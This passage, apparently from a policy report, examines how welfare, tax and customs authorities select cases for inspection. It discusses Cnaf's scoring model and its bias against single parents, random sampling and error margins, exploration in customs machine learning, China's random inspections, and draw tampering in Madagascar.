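Two ports might each handle 10,000 declarations a year, 5% of them wrong. For historical reasons, customs checks 900 declarations at the first port and finds 45 errors, but checks only 100 at the second and finds 5. If the analysts treat every unchecked declaration as correct, the first port looks nine times as risky. Customs then uses the model to send more inspectors there, they find more errors, and those errors become further "evidence" against the first port in the next version of the model. This feedback loop looks like success to customs, because the inspectors keep finding errors where they are sent.

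Analysts can avoid this version of the mistake by counting errors per check, which gives 5% for both ports. But the rate per check can still mislead. If all 100 checks at the second port had followed tip-offs, officers might have found errors in 40 of them, and the port would look high-risk even though its declarations are no worse on average. Once the model stops selecting a port for checks, the error rate there could triple without showing up in the records.

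Cnaf says it rules out feedback loops by freezing the model for several years instead of updating it as new results come in. Freezing prevents the loop only between revisions. If the analysts trained the next version on files that the current one had selected, the loop would start again, but more slowly. The random sample protects against this, provided that Cnaf uses a fresh one for each revision.

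Freezing a model also has a drawback, because benefit rules can change after it is built. Cnaf built its previous model on data from October 2015 to March 2017 and used it from late 2019 until the end of 2025. The model did not account for the 2019 reform of the *prime d'activité* or the 2021 reform of housing benefits, so inspectors were choosing whom to visit based on rules that had since changed.

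### Single parents at the top of the list

Using a random sample or removing sensitive characteristics does not make the scores equal across groups. Journalists and campaigners who analysed an older version of the model found that single-parent families were 16% of recipients but faced 36% of the checks, according to a document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament.

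Cnaf's own figures are consistent with this. Single parents made up 43% of the top 5% of scores under both the 2018 model and model 1. Under model 2 the share is 40%. Under the 2018 model, they made up 49% of the top 1%.

Cnaf replies that single parents do have more overpayments, and that 31% of their files contain a long one, compared with 18% of all files. It denies that the model targets family types. According to Cnaf, the scores follow the rules of the benefits, some of which cause more mistakes than others, and certain groups score high because their files combine several complications. The single mother in the example fits this account, since her score comes entirely from the amount and type of her benefits, with nothing added for being a single parent.

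This explains part of the gap. If single parents are 16% of recipients, about 15% or 16% of other households have a long overpayment, so single parents are about twice as likely to have one. But about 13% of single parents are in the top 5% of scores, compared with 3.4% of other households, which makes single parents about four times as likely to be there. A cut-off near the top magnifies differences between groups, much as a population that is slightly taller on average supplies a large share of the very tallest people. Cnaf recognises this effect and expects single parents to account for about half of the files if inspectors check the top 1%, and 40% to 43% if they check the top 5%. Checking more households would reduce the disparity.

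The critics do not accept that a higher risk justifies the difference. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) demands a ban on behalf of 25 organisations that have taken Cnaf to court, and says France's rights ombudsperson has confirmed the discrimination. The coalition's lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, makes two separate arguments in *Mémoire en observations*, a court filing of January 2026.

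Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh regards the concentration of protected groups among the highest scores as indirect discrimination, meaning that seemingly neutral criteria disadvantage those groups. He lists single parents, especially single mothers, as well as households with a member from outside the EU, which are over-represented even though the model does not use nationality. Cnaf objected in court that its study of the top 5% was not reliable evidence about the people inspectors actually check. He answers that the study covered every recipient in 2024, and that a disparity in the top 5% is very unlikely to disappear among the smaller group who are checked. Cnaf's figure for the top 1% supports him, at least for single parents.

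He also argues that the model discriminates directly whenever a characteristic related to poverty or family situation has an odds ratio above 1. He accepts that Cnaf needs such data to calculate a benefit, since that alone puts nobody at a disadvantage, but he thinks using the data to decide whom to investigate does put people at a disadvantage.

This second argument applies to any model that predicts overpayments, because nearly all the benefits that cause them depend on income, so any such model will contain such characteristics. Cnaf says the only alternative is a random draw, which the coalition might accept, since it wants the scoring abolished. One of his weaker examples is an odds ratio of 1.9 connected with child maintenance. The ratio is the same whether a household declares that it receives maintenance or that it does not, and together these households make up 55% of the sample.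 The characteristic probably identifies people who have to fill in the quarterly income form more than it identifies separated parents.

Cnaf's case is also incomplete, because it has shown that single parents have more overpayments on average, but not that those its model selects are overpaid as often as the other people it selects. If their hit rate were lower, the model would be overestimating their risk. Cnaf has promised to monitor each group's share of the checks and the overall hit rate, but its list of indicators does not include each group's hit rate.

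Even equal hit rates would not end the dispute, because correctly paid single parents would still get more visits, as DUO's honest students did. A member of the ethics committee pointed out that an algorithm cannot meet every standard of fairness at once, so one has to choose among them. Cnaf also suggested to the committee that the model may prevent inspectors from relying on their own, possibly biased, criteria. This concern about inspectors is reasonable, since DUO's officials greatly increased the disparity that the points table had produced.

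### Who gets checked depends on the target

Part of the disparity comes from the threshold of €600 in six months, which was set before the computer processed any data. An overpayment has to average €100 a month to reach that threshold, so a household that receives €80 a month can hardly have one that large, however careless its declarations are. Cnaf acknowledges that larger benefits raise the risk "mechanically". By choosing a fixed amount, it directed the checks towards households that depend on benefits for much of their income. When its working group asked what would happen with a threshold of €1,000, Cnaf answered that finding out would require a disproportionate amount of work, because it would have to build an entirely new model.

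*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined about 148 million US tax returns for 2014. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, does not record race, so the researchers used each taxpayer's name and neighbourhood to estimate how likely the person was to be Black. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, although its selection methods did not use race. Most of the difference arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers that the IRS pays through the tax system.

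The researchers then trained models on random audits of these claimants and simulated what would happen if the IRS pursued different goals. When the goal was to find the largest amounts of unreported tax, the model did not select Black taxpayers more often than others. It did select them more often when the goal was to minimise the number of audits that found nothing, or to find wrongly claimed credits instead of all unreported tax.

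Two agencies that use the same data and method can audit different people if their goals differ. For example, one taxpayer might have a 90% chance of having claimed $500 too much, and another, who runs a small business, a 40% chance of having hidden $5,000. An agency that wants each audit to find something would pick the first, while one that wants to recover the most money would pick the second, because the expected amount is $2,000 rather than $450.

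The choice also has a practical cause, since business income is harder to audit than a claim for a child, which the IRS can often query by letter. In the simulations, limiting the number of complicated returns the agency could audit also raised the audit rate of Black taxpayers. A high hit rate can therefore be a sign that an agency is targeting small, easy errors by poor people.

These results come from simulations, and names and addresses are an imperfect guide to race. They are still relevant to the French dispute because Cnaf's model has a yes-or-no target, which counts an overpayment of €610 as much as one of €20,000. The American result does not prove that a target based on amounts would reduce the share of single parents among the files selected in France, where the largest overpayments may well occur in files with the largest benefits. But it undermines the claim that a random draw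 is the only alternative to the present model, since Cnaf could also change what its model predicts.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to remove the bias from a model before relying on it. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, describe Smart Check, which the city developed to decide which welfare applications needed a closer look. Unlike Cnaf's checks, these would take place before any money was paid out. The city hoped to investigate fewer innocent people and to make more of its investigations justified.

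The developers chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, gave it 15 characteristics and left out gender and nationality. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Amsterdam's training data were weaker than Cnaf's because caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the records could reflect the caseworkers' suspicions.

In the first tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than other applicants. The developers then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. The difference in wrong flags between the groups largely disappeared, and the city went ahead with a pilot on live applications in 2023.

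The pilot covered almost 1,600 applications over three months. This time the bias was reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applications than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding the ones that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it.

One small pilot cannot show that a fair model is impossible. The model flagged only some of the 1,600 applications, so each group contains few wrong flags, and chance could account for some of the reversal. The pilot does show that a correction that works on old files may fail on new applicants. A city that had stopped after the first round of tests would have announced that the model was fair and then put it into use with its bias undetected. Smart Check also failed the simpler test of doing better than the caseworkers, and it would have failed that test even without any bias.

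### Generative models

The models above assign numbers to cases. Generative models, the kind behind chatbots, can process and produce text, so they are attractive for material that a regression cannot use directly, such as a trader's description of goods or a letter explaining a change of address.

Cnaf had not moved its risk analysis in that direction by early 2026. It told its ethics committee in October 2025 that it was not yet using AI on an industrial scale, and it planned to open the discussion at the March and June 2026 meetings. The minutes of the June 2025 meeting, Cnaf's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025), list its guide to good practice for generative AI on the agenda, but the committee ran out of time to discuss it. Cnaf deliberately kept logistic regression to select files because people can see what each characteristic contributes.

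Switching to a generative model would make the ranking harder to explain. Anyone with Cnaf's list of odds ratios can work out why the single mother ranks above the couple. A language model can generate a fluent explanation for flagging a file, but that explanation may not match what produced the result. An authority could limit the problem by using the language model only to extract facts from documents, such as the date of a move, and calculating the score with a regression. It would still have to check a random sample of those facts by hand, since a misread date would enter the score as if the household had declared it.

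## Random selection

Random selection is a poor way to find violations, but it provides information that rules and scores cannot. Cnaf trained its model on files that staff had drawn at random, and DUO knew how much better its selection was than chance only because it had also checked random samples of students.

An authority may draw cases at random to measure how much error exists, to collect unbiased training data, to keep evaders uncertain or to share the burden of checks equally. These purposes need different designs, so a draw that suits one may be useless for another.

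### Measuring how much error exists

Suppose a tax office draws 20,000 of its 2,000,000 returns at random, checks them all and finds errors in 1,000. Its best estimate of the error rate is 1,000/20,000, or 5%. Another draw would have picked other returns, so the office also needs a margin:

```
margin = 1.96 * sqrt(p * (1 - p) / n)
       = 1.96 * sqrt(0.05 * 0.95 / 20,000)
       = 0.003
```

Here p is the share of checked returns with an error and n is the number of checks. The factor 1.96 gives a 95% margin, meaning that if the office repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true rate. The error rate is 5%, give or take 0.3 percentage points, so between 94,000 and 106,000 returns are wrong.

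The margin of error depends far more on the number of checks than on the number of returns. The tax office would get almost the same margin if it had 200 million returns instead of 2 million. But halving the margin takes four times as many checks, and small samples give imprecise estimates. DUO's second random sample covered 293 students, so its 3.8% rate of misuse has a margin of about 2.2 percentage points. If the tax office wanted a separate figure for each of 50 branches, it would have 400 checks per branch and a margin of about 2.1 points.

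The formula holds only if the office draws from a complete list and checks every return it draws. If staff skip taxpayers who do not answer letters, the 5% estimate applies only to those who do. The margin of error also covers only chance variation in which returns are drawn. If the auditors overlook a fifth of all errors, the true rate is 6.25%, and a larger sample will not correct the estimate.

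An agency can estimate the error rate across all cases even if some are more likely to be selected than others, as long as each case's chance of selection is known and above zero. Suppose a customs service receives 100,000 declarations. It checks the 9,000 with the highest risk scores and finds errors in 2,500. It also checks 1,000 of the other 91,000 at random and finds errors in 50. Each randomly selected declaration represents 91, so the low-scoring group contains an estimated 50 × 91 = 4,550 wrong declarations. The total is then about 7,050, or 7% of all declarations, compared with 28% of the high-scoring ones.

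Ayaydın (2023), in *Towards an Assessment Framework for Inspection Strategies*, examined how the Dutch food safety authority could combine risk-based and random inspections. Risk-based visits catch more violations, but their results describe only the high-risk part of the industry. She concluded that no single method suits every inspectorate. Weighting solves the statistical problem, but an inspectorate still has to decide how many visits to likely violators it will give up to get a representative picture.

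### Training data and the cost of exploring

A random sample supplies unbiased training cases, but many of them are ordinary and do little to improve the model. Researchers have therefore tried to direct some checks at cases where the model's prediction is uncertain. They call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which is checking the cases with the highest scores.

Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, using import records from three African countries, which they call M, N and T. Customs there had inspected nearly every import, so the researchers knew which ones were fraudulent and could replay several years of trade to see what a given strategy would have found.

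They started each replay with a month of data and an inspection rate of 100%, then lowered the rate by ten percentage points a week until it reached 10%. Each week they retrained the model using only the results for the imports that the strategy had selected. One strategy always selected the imports with the highest fraud scores. Another selected 90% of its inspections that way and the remaining 10% at random. The last two columns of the table give the extra revenue each strategy collected, as a share of what a perfect selection would have collected.

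| Country | Imports | Fraudulent imports | Highest scores only | 90% highest scores, 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.42 million, 2013–2016 | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 1.93 million, 2013–2017 | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 4.17 million, 2015–2019 | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In M, both strategies improved over the years, and in N both stayed good. In T, the strategy without exploration repeatedly broke down, while the mixed strategy remained stable and found more than twice as many frauds over the whole period with the same number of inspections.

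Without exploration, the model in T kept selecting familiar importers, and it chose about 411,000 items from only 1,392 importers. Meanwhile trade was changing, and for one product a new country replaced the two main suppliers. The mixed strategy left out about 255,000 of the items this model selected. Of those, 5.9% were fraudulent, compared with 8.2% of all imports, so customs would have found more fraud by selecting the same number of items at random.

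One importer in T had brought in 59 shipments over two and a half years, eight of them fraudulent, before an exploratory inspection caught him. The model would never have selected him without exploration, but after that inspection it detected several of his later frauds.

Exploration costs some revenue at first, but Kim and colleagues say little about how much. Their clearest figure comes from a test with 100,000 artificial imports spread over one year, which is too short for the benefits to appear. The strategy without random inspections collected 30.3% of the possible revenue, and the one with them collected 29.1%, or about 4% less. The loss is small because the random inspections replace the lowest-ranked tenth of the model's choices, which would not have brought in much.

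In week 120, the best share of exploration was 1% in country M and 30% in country T. A customs service cannot know beforehand which country it resembles, so about 10% seems a reasonable precaution. That share did no harm in M and N in the long run and prevented a collapse in T.

More elaborate exploration, which targets varied and uncertain items, raised the result in T only from 56.7% to 57.7% at best. A simple random draw is nearly as good for training, and the service can use the same inspections to estimate its error rate, as in the weighting example above. It cannot easily do that with items it chose because the model's predictions for them were uncertain.

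These are replays of past trade using a model the team built, and only one of the three countries showed a collapse. The importers in the records also could not adapt their behaviour to the new selection method.

### Keeping evaders uncertain

Real importers can change their behaviour. If a trader discovers that a model never selects small shipments of shoes from a certain country, she can declare other goods as shoes. A random draw gives every kind of declaration some chance of being inspected.

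Kim and colleagues built this idea into one version of their system. If the model's recent results fall below a set level, the system draws the exploratory inspections at random, in case importers have worked out the model's patterns.

To deter violations, the authority should announce that it selects cases at random, keep the selected cases secret until the check begins, and exempt nobody. Secrecy matters less for measurement, as long as nobody can correct a file between the selection and the check.

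A small chance of a check does not by itself make fraud unprofitable. Suppose a trader saves €10,000 in duty by cheating and, if caught, has to pay the duty and a fine of €10,000. With a 1% chance of a check, her expected gain is €9,900 and her expected fine is €100. Cheating would remain profitable on average until the chance of a check reached 50%. But over 100 shipments, her chance of at least one check is 63%, and a single discovery can raise her risk score for every later shipment. Random selection therefore deters people mainly in combination with a score. *Tax Fraud Reduction Using Analytics in an East European Country* (Ruzgas, Kižauskienė and colleagues, 2023) cites research that more frequent audits can reduce tax avoidance, but that research concerns audits in general and does not show how much random ones add.

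### Square-root sampling

An authority can also draw at random while giving risky groups a higher chance of selection. In 2009, the computer scientist William Press proposed that airports screen people in proportion to the square root of their risk. If members of one group are nine times as likely as others to be dangerous, airports would screen them three times as often.

Suppose one of 1,000 regular travellers is an attacker. Each of 100 high-risk travellers is nine times as likely to be the attacker as each of the other 900, so the attacker is equally likely to be inside or outside the high-risk group. Screeners pick one traveller at a time and do not remember whom they have already picked.

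| How often screeners pick a group member, compared with another traveller | Chance per pick, group member | Chance per pick, other traveller | Average picks until they find the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Nine times as often | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Three times as often | 1 in 400 | 1 in 1,200 | 800 |

The last figure is the average of 400 picks if the attacker is in the group and 1,200 if he is not. Screening in proportion to risk is no faster than ignoring risk, because the screeners keep picking the same innocent members of the group. In general, if traveller i has probability p_i of being the attacker and screeners pick him with probability q_i each time, the average number of picks is the sum of all p_i/q_i. That sum is smallest when each q_i is proportional to the square root of p_i.

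The result assumes that there is one rare offender, that a check always identifies him, that all checks require the same resources, and that he does not change his behaviour to look like a low-risk traveller. Most importantly, it assumes that the screeners keep no record of earlier picks. If they did, they could check the high-risk group first and then everyone else, and would need about 300 picks on average. The rule therefore fits airports better than a benefits agency, which knows whose file it checked last month. Customs is in between, since it knows its importers but each shipment is new.

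The risk estimates also have to be accurate, though the rule reduces the effect of errors. If an authority believes that a group is nine times as risky as others when the risk is actually equal, it will check the group's members three times too often instead of nine. That is still a heavy burden on the honest people in the group.

### China's double random inspections

In China, the main arguments for random selection have been that it treats businesses fairly and prevents bribery. China Services Info's *Streamlined market supervision to facilitate business* cites a count of 54 departments with enforcement powers, whose repeated checks annoyed companies. China Daily reports that the premier came across random inspection on a visit to customs officials in Tianjin in 2014 and had it promoted because it gave officials fewer opportunities to profit from their powers.

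A circular the following year, which the government summarised in *China to promote random inspections* (2015), told departments to choose both the company and the inspector at random. This "double random" method stops inspectors from choosing which companies to pressure and companies from arranging for a friendly inspector. In 2019 China's cabinet, the State Council (国务院 (2019) in Chinese), extended the method in principle to all administrative inspections in market regulation outside special key areas.

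China's National Bureau of Statistics describes a careful version of random selection in *统计部门推广随机抽查实施方案* ("Plan to extend random checks in statistics"). Under the plan, the bureau selects whom to inspect at random from the full list of people and firms that have to answer the surveys concerned. For national inspections, it also draws the inspectors from a national pool, leaving out those from the province under inspection.

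Companies do not all have the same chance of being selected for inspection, because sharing the burden is not the only aim. Regulators now also sort companies into four credit-risk classes, from A (low risk) to D (high risk). "Credit risk" here means how likely a company is to break the law or act dishonestly, as Mondaq's *China's SAMR introduces new rules to advance the classified management* explains. Regulators publish inspection results but use the classes only internally, according to China Briefing's *China’s Corporate Credit Risk Classification System*.

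The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) requires regulators to draw at least 3% of companies for checks on their disclosures. The rule, *企业公示信息抽查办法* (2014) ("Measures for spot checks of company disclosures"), was revised in March 2025 and now requires regulators to take the credit-risk classes into account. Under one Fujian district's 2026 plan, *2026年全区市场监管系统协同检查计划* ("Coordinated inspection plan"), companies in class B have a 2.5% chance of being drawn, those in class C 9% and those in class D 11%. Companies in class A are exempt.

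With these figures, each violation found in class B stands for 40 companies and each one in class D for about nine, so a statistician can still estimate how common violations are in the classes that are drawn. Class A has no usable weight because its chance of selection is zero. If its companies start to cheat, the draw will never reveal it, and regulators have to rely on complaints and irregularities in their data.

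The market regulator of Pingjiang County in Hunan province, 平江县市场监督管理局 (2026), also exempts class A and limits routine inspections to two a year per company, apart from special cases, unless the county government agrees to more. The limit protects companies from harassment, but a company that has had its second visit in May knows that it probably won't be inspected again that year. The regulator could have kept a small chance of inspection for every company, much as it does in its plan for food sellers. These have a separate risk grade, and the regulator randomly selects 1% of those in the lowest-risk grade and inspects all of those in the highest.

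Whether the system has reduced the burden on companies is uncertain. SAMR (市场监管总局, 2024) acknowledged that arbitrary, overlapping and repeated inspections persisted in some places. In June 2026 a vice-minister of justice claimed, according to China Daily, that inspections had become much less frequent and more precise. Officials can measure frequency by counting inspections, but to show that selection has become more precise, they would need to compare its hit rates with those from a random sample, including a rate for class A.

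### How insiders corrupted a draw in Madagascar

Assigning inspectors at random prevents collusion only if nobody can interfere with the assignment. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) examines the port of Toamasina, which collects over three quarters of Madagascar's non-oil tax revenue. On average, 16 inspectors worked there, each responsible for about $17 million in taxes a year on a salary of around $11,000.

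Under the official rules, software sends each new declaration to the available inspector with the fewest pending cases. Brokers, who file declarations for importers, should therefore have no influence over who handles theirs. An inspector who clears a sixteenth of all declarations should clear about a sixteenth of each broker's. A typical broker files 173 declarations in half a year, so that inspector should clear about 11 of them. It is very unlikely that the inspector would clear 40 by chance.

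The researchers ran this comparison for every pair of inspector and broker, and used simulated draws to see how large a difference luck could produce. They found that 10.3% of declarations belonged to pairs that met too often. Inspectors cleared these declarations faster and were less likely to report fraud, although the declarations were riskier than average. By a rough calculation, the port would have collected 3% more tax without the scheme. In any half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55% of the loss.

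Chalendard and colleagues infer that brokers bribed staff in the customs IT department or the port manager, who could reassign declarations by hand, for example when an inspector was absent. They did not observe any bribes, but the suspicious pairings almost disappeared when customs handed the draw to an outside company in November 2017, which makes the inference much stronger.

A few months later the suspicious pairings returned. The company ran the draw honestly for the declarations it received, but customs staff withheld 7.2% of all declarations from it, apparently by switching off, for certain periods, the software that triggered the draw. The company discovered this by comparing the declarations in its draws with those that had cleared customs. The suspicious pairings occurred only among the withheld declarations.

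The most corrupt inspectors also collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues, because they had arranged to receive the most valuable declarations. A manager who judged inspectors by revenue would have rewarded them. The test for manipulated draws is more reliable than revenue, and the researchers write on a World Bank blog that any customs agency can apply it to its own records.

### Making a draw verifiable

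The Madagascar test detects cheating afterwards, and only when it is frequent enough to stand out. An authority can also design a draw so that outsiders can check each result.

Computers usually calculate "random" numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. An official who can choose the seed after seeing the list of companies can try different seeds until the software selects a company he wants to harass. If the draw selects 3% of companies, he needs about 33 attempts on average, which a computer can run in a fraction of a second.

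To prevent this, the authority can commit to a seed in advance. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Anyone can calculate the code from the text, but finding a text that matches a given code is practically impossible. A weekly draw might work like this:

```
Sunday noon:       publish code = hash(secret_seed)
Sunday evening:    take public_number from the national lottery
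case i arrives:    r = hash(secret_seed, public_number, i), scaled to 0-1
                   select the case if r < chance[i]
end of the week:   publish secret_seed
```

Once the authority publishes the seed, anyone can confirm that it matches Sunday's code and recalculate r for any case. The lottery number prevents the authority from choosing a convenient seed before the week starts. The same calculation can assign the inspector.

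An insider who knows the secret seed can still work out which case numbers will be selected and warn a broker, so two separate bodies could each hold half of the seed. The system must assign case numbers in order, so that a broker cannot pick a safe one, and the authority has to fix each case's chance of selection before it knows r. These measures would not have stopped staff in Toamasina from withholding declarations. To make a missing number or an unlisted case noticeable, the authority also has to publish a daily count of numbered cases and give each trader a receipt.

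Some Chinese rules require anti-corruption staff to attend the draw and record it with photographs or sound. A witness can confirm that someone ran the draw, but not that the list in the computer was complete. Even a perfect draw cannot ensure that the inspector does an honest job.

### Do random checks waste effort?

In the tax office's sample, 19,000 of the 20,000 taxpayers had made no error. They had to look for receipts and answer letters although nobody had any reason to suspect them. With Senegal's base rate of 0.7%, 19,860 taxpayers would have been in this position.

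Ruzgas and colleagues report a related criticism, that nobody can predict what a random audit will find. This is true of a single audit, but the total yield of many random audits is more predictable than that of most other ways of selecting cases. If 5% of returns contain an error, audits of 20,000 randomly selected returns will find between 940 and 1,060 with errors 19 times out of 20.

Random selection yields too little to be the main method. When Kim and colleagues selected all inspections at random, customs collected between 8% and 11% of the possible revenue, about what one would expect from inspecting a tenth of the goods. A small random share is much easier to defend because it replaces only the least promising of the other checks. In country T, those checks would often have found no more than the random ones did.

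Random selection gives every honest person the same chance of being checked. If an authority draws 1% of people each year, each person can expect a check about once a century. Profiling can send inspectors to the same honest person again and again, as Press's example shows, and DUO's unfounded visits fell mainly on certain groups. However, a person selected at random gets no reason related to her own conduct. An equal chance of selection also does not make the burden equal, since a day's delay may ruin a small fruit importer and hardly matter to a supermarket chain.

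The objection is strongest when the check is intrusive. An authority cannot avoid the problem by checking the random cases less thoroughly, because it could not then compare the results with those of its ordinary checks. If only a home visit can detect an error, the authority has to visit the homes of people nobody suspects to measure how common the error is.

An authority can keep the number of random checks low even when it has many cases. To estimate an error rate of around 5% to within one percentage point, it needs about 1,800 checks, whether it has a hundred thousand cases or ten million. Cnaf's random training files covered fewer than one household in a thousand. A small customs service that can open only 2,000 containers a year would need nearly all its inspections to reach the same margin. It may have to accept a rougher estimate or pool smaller samples from several years, though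 part of the pooled data will then be out of date.

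## How the three methods are joined in a live control

Fixed rules, risk scores and random draws all create work for the same inspectors. If a rule sends 150 containers to inspection, there is less time for containers with high scores, and a random draw takes time from both. An authority that uses all three methods has to decide which comes first, how many checks each may use, and what to do when they select more cases in a day than the staff can handle. In concurrent control it has to decide this in advance, because declarations arrive all day and the goods are already waiting.

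### The order of the steps

Authorities differ in the details, but a sensible procedure for a customs service looks like this:

```
before the day starts:
    reserve some checks for the random draw
    estimate how many checks the mandatory rules will need
    set a cut-off score that uses up the rest

for each declaration:
    if data are missing or impossible:   return it to the trader
    calculate the risk score
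    if a mandatory rule applies:         route = rule
    else if score >= cut-off:            route = score
    else if the draw selects it:         route = random
    else:                                route = none, release the goods
    if route is not none:                assign a lane and an official
    record the data, score, route and result
```

The data check comes first because every later step relies on the data. A rule about the value of goods cannot work properly if the trader typed the value into the field for weight. Vijayakumar (2025), in *Technology-centric and Data-Driven Customs Risk Management for Supply Chain Security*, cites an estimate that the average customs transaction involves 20 to 30 parties and 200 pieces of data, and that people retype 60% to 70% of the data at least once. The estimate is more than ten years old, but it shows how many chances there are for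 mistakes. In India, where Vijayakumar is a customs officer, importers have unique codes, but the names of their foreign suppliers arrive as free text. Indian customs uses software to group similar names and addresses under one code, so that different spellings of a supplier's name are not counted as different suppliers.

Mandatory rules cover checks that customs must make however low the risk, such as looking for the licence that must accompany a shipment of explosives. They are applied before the scores because a shipment needs its licence even if its score is low. If the rules select 480 declarations on a day when staff can make 500 checks, only 20 checks are left for everything else. Unless the service reserves some checks for the random draw, it will make no random checks on the busiest days and will not know what got through.

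Cnaf can rank all its households once a month and let inspectors start at the top. A port has to decide as declarations arrive, and the highest score of the day may come at five in the afternoon, so it needs a cut-off in advance, such as the score that 3% of recent declarations exceeded. If two inspectors are ill on Tuesday, the cut-off has to rise, and customs may release a shipment that it would have checked on Monday. This looks arbitrary to the trader, but shipments would queue if the cut-off stayed the same. Under the new EU customs code, goods count as released if nobody selects them for a check in time, and the European Commission can set different periods for different kinds of traffic and border crossings.

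The draw then gives every remaining declaration the same small chance of being checked. Software should also assign the official who does each check, with safeguards against the kind of tampering that brokers and insiders carried out in Madagascar.

The record has to include how a case was selected as well as the result of the check. If a file contains only "checked, no violation", nobody can later calculate separate hit rates for the rules, the scores and the random draw. Officials should also record when they add a case on a hunch or remove a flag, or their decision will count as a success or failure of the software.

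### One day's declarations

Suppose a customs service receives 10,000 declarations in a day and can check 500 of them. It uses 50 of those checks on declarations selected at random.

| Route | Declarations checked | Violations found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory rules | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| Risk scores | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Random draw from the remaining 9,550 | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Total | 500 | 106 | 21% |

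The service knows that it found 106 violations, but not how many it missed. Only the random draw can help it estimate that number. The draw found one violation in 50 checks, or 2%, and 2% of 9,550 is 191. Adding the 105 violations that the rules and scores found gives an estimate of about 296 violations that day, of which the service caught 36%.

That figure is almost useless because it depends on a single violation. With so few hits, the usual formula for a random sample's margin of error doesn't work. It gives 2% plus or minus 3.9 percentage points, a range that starts below zero. A statistician would instead look for the true rates that fit the result. At a true rate of 0.05%, a draw of 50 would find at least one violation only 2.5% of the time, and at 10.7% it would find one or none only 2.5% of the time. These two rates are the ends of a 95% interval, which puts the number of violations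 in the 9,550 declarations between about 5 and about 1,000. On the same interval, the service caught between 9% and 96% of all the violations that day.

The estimate would have doubled to 382 if the draw had included a second violation, and fallen to zero if it had included none. Even if the true rate is 2%, the draw finds nothing on 36% of days. A manager who takes an empty draw as proof that the rules and scores catch everything will therefore often be wrong.

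Over 20 working days, the service would have 1,000 random checks. If they found 20 violations, the interval would narrow to roughly 120 to 290 per day. This is precise enough for planning if the trade, the rules and the cut-off have not changed much during the month.

The 50 checks do support the conclusion that the scores did better than chance. The scores had a hit rate of 20%. A random draw from everything that the rules left over would have had a hit rate of about 11%, even if the remaining declarations contained 1,000 violations.

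Using the scores to choose the 50 declarations now picked at random would gain little, because the new choices would rank below the 300 already checked. If a tenth of them contained violations, the service would find five a day instead of one, and those four extra violations would be less than 4% of the total.

The 30% hit rate for the rules can also overstate what they add to the scores. Suppose 100 of the 150 declarations also had scores above the cut-off, and 42 of the 45 violations were among them. Then the rules alone contributed 50 checks and three violations, a hit rate of 6%. The service can discover this only if the software scores every declaration, including those a rule has already selected, and records every method that would have selected it. A rule on explosives may be worth keeping even if it hardly ever finds anything, but a rule meant to catch undervalued shoes should be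 kept only if it finds enough violations that the scores would miss.

### Customs lanes

Customs services usually sort declarations into lanes by how thorough the check will be. In a common colour scheme, green means immediate release, yellow means a check of the documents, and red means a physical inspection. Some services add a blue lane, in which customs releases the goods at once but auditors examine the file later.

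The lanes let customs match the check to the suspected problem. If a rule finds that a certificate is missing, an official can deal with it in the yellow lane without opening the container. A high score for smuggling calls for the red lane, because the papers may be in order. The random cases need as thorough a check as the service can manage. If they all go to the yellow lane, the draw measures only errors in the documents, not what is in the containers.

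A red-lane check is expensive for the trader as well as for customs. Under Article 65 of the new EU code, in the Council of the European Union's text, the importer or exporter pays for transporting the goods to the place of examination and for all handling. Customs pays only for the analysis or examination of samples. Of the 500 traders checked in the example, 394 had committed no violation, but those of them in the red lane would still have had to pay for transport and handling.

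If customs examines only part of a consignment, the result applies to all goods of the same kind in it. A trader who thinks the rest is different can ask for a further examination, but once customs has released the goods, the trader must prove that nobody has altered them.

### The world trade rule

The World Trade Organization requires its members to operate a risk management system for customs "to the extent possible". WTO's *Measure 7.4*, which contains this part of the Trade Facilitation Agreement, lists criteria that members may use, including the tariff code, the description and value of the goods, the country of origin, the country of shipment, the type of transport and the trader's record. Members may also add random checks.

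The rule also prohibits arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade. Country of origin is on the list of acceptable criteria, but a customs service could easily misuse it. Inspecting all shoes from one country is reasonable if its shoes have a bad record, but it is a disguised trade barrier if the purpose is to protect a local shoemaker. The selection rule can be identical in both cases, so reading it will not reveal the purpose. Random inspections can provide evidence, because they show whether shoes from that country break the rules more often than shoes from elsewhere.

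Many countries have been slow to comply. Vijayakumar reports that in 2023 members worldwide had implemented 63.7% of their commitments on risk management, one of the five lowest rates for any measure. In a 2021 international survey, about half of the participating countries still relied on document checks and physical inspections of goods at the border.

Other countries have gone well beyond simple criteria. Indian customs has developed machine-learning models for several of the uses Vijayakumar lists, such as finding unusually high or low prices, tariff codes that do not match the goods, and importers whose behaviour suddenly changes. Software can also extract data from invoices and compare them with the declaration, or pick out suspicious X-ray images. A service that uses several such models must combine their results into one score or give each a share of the checks, and record which of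 them selected each case. Vijayakumar helped to introduce risk targeting in India and argues for more of it, so her article is better evidence of what the models are for than of how well they work.

### The EU's new customs code

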